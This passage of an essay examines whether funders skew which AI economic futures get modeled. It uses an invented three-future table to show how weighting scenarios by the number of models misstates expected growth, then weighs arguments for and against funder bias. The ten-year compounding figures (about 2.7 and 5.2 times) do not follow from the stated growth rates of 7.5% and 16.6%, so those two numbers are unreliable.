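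Independent researchers have also used the report's data. Cunningham and colleagues cite its finding that Anthropic's engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. They call the size of such gains hard to interpret, because more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. The figure is one of the few available, and researchers have it because Anthropic chose to measure and publish it.

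### Counting models as if they were probabilities

Many readers will see the finished scenarios without knowing who funded them, and they may mistake the number of models of a future for a sign of how likely it is.

This invented example has three possible futures. AI transforms the economy in the first, helps it modestly in the second, and contributes nothing in the third because a serious accident leads to a long halt. The table shows each future's true probability, annual growth rate and share of the published models.

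| Future | Probability | Annual growth | Share of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformation | 0.3 | 20% | 0.8 |
| Modest help | 0.5 | 3% | 0.2 |
| Long halt | 0.2 | 0% | 0 |

Expected growth is 0.3 × 20% + 0.5 × 3% + 0.2 × 0%, or 7.5%. A reader who weights the futures by their share of the models gets 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 3%, or 16.6%. Each model is accurate about the future it describes, so the error of 9.1 percentage points comes entirely from the weights. The error grows with time. After ten years, the economy is on average about 2.7 times its present size in the first calculation and about 5.2 times in the second.

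The share of models can be misleading, as can the average. Suppose a government's pension plan works as long as growth is at least 2%. The plan has a 20% chance of failing, but someone who relies on the share of models will think it safe, because no model describes the halt. One study of the halt would be more useful to the government than ten more of the first future.

Better estimates of how likely each AI future is would have to come from something other than the number of models. Expert panels are one possible source, since they ask directly how likely an outcome is. As with the papers on soda and exercise, a model's content can also be a good reason to change a probability. If Cunningham and colleagues are right that feedback is currently too weak for a self-sustaining acceleration, a reader should think such an acceleration less likely in the near future, even though their paper adds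 to the number of models about it.

### An untested hypothesis

Sponsors may have skewed which AI futures get modeled, but no study seems to have measured whether they have. The counts of AI papers by topic compared what companies and universities publish on safety, not the assumptions about the future in models that different sponsors fund.

To test it, someone would have to collect the models and scenarios published since about 2020 and record which futures each one covers and who paid for it. If 80% of the models with one kind of sponsor were about transformation, compared with 50% of the rest, a study would need about 39 models in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The table above has only nine works, and a complete search might not find enough. Even a clear difference would not show whether the money had changed anyone's choice of topic.

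One good reason to doubt the hypothesis is that the first funders seem to have picked a subject that others were ignoring. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* says that relatively few people working on AI governance shared its focus on transformative AI. If most economists assumed that AI would have modest effects, paying Cotra and Davidson to examine large ones made the research as a whole less lopsided. But that defence fits 2020 better than 2026, when several teams published models of accelerating AI progress within months of one another. A funder that wanted to fill a gap today would probably choose a different subject.

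Modeling is also cheap. Acemoglu's estimate is a product of three numbers, and anyone can change GATE's settings online. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) puts the basic cost of running the institute in 2026 at $4.1 million for about 13 staff, far less than a large drug trial costs. A sponsor can hardly monopolize a field in which a professor with a laptop can publish a rival answer, and critics of fast scenarios have easily found an audience. However, building and updating a detailed model costs more than criticizing one, and some of the data modelers need are available only from AI companies.

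The sponsors' interests also differ. A soda company gains if people blame obesity on lack of exercise, but it's unclear which future a charity worried about catastrophe would want researchers to find. Stories of fast progress might bring attention to its cause, but they might also help AI companies raise money, which the charity could regret. Epoch AI holds some AI and semiconductor shares as part of a diversified portfolio, which gives it a small stake in fast growth. It says that any gains would pay for more research in the futures where its work matters most. Those who worry about AI and those who sell it may both prefer dramatic scenarios, so their disagreement about policy doesn't guarantee that their biases cancel out.

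Finally, some futures are hard to model no matter who pays. Economists have decades of data on how investment affects output, but almost none on how often AI systems cause disasters or how long companies would stop work afterwards, so any number they chose would be close to a guess. Modelers can also exclude futures with fast growth for mathematical convenience. GATE leaves out AI's effect on research in other fields partly because including it would, for many settings, produce growth that its method can't handle. The paper acknowledges that this might make its estimates too conservative.

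Difficulty doesn't explain every gap. A modeller can work out what a three-year halt in training after an accident would do to growth and investment without predicting the accident, just as Korinek and Suh work out what happens to wages without predicting when AGI will arrive.
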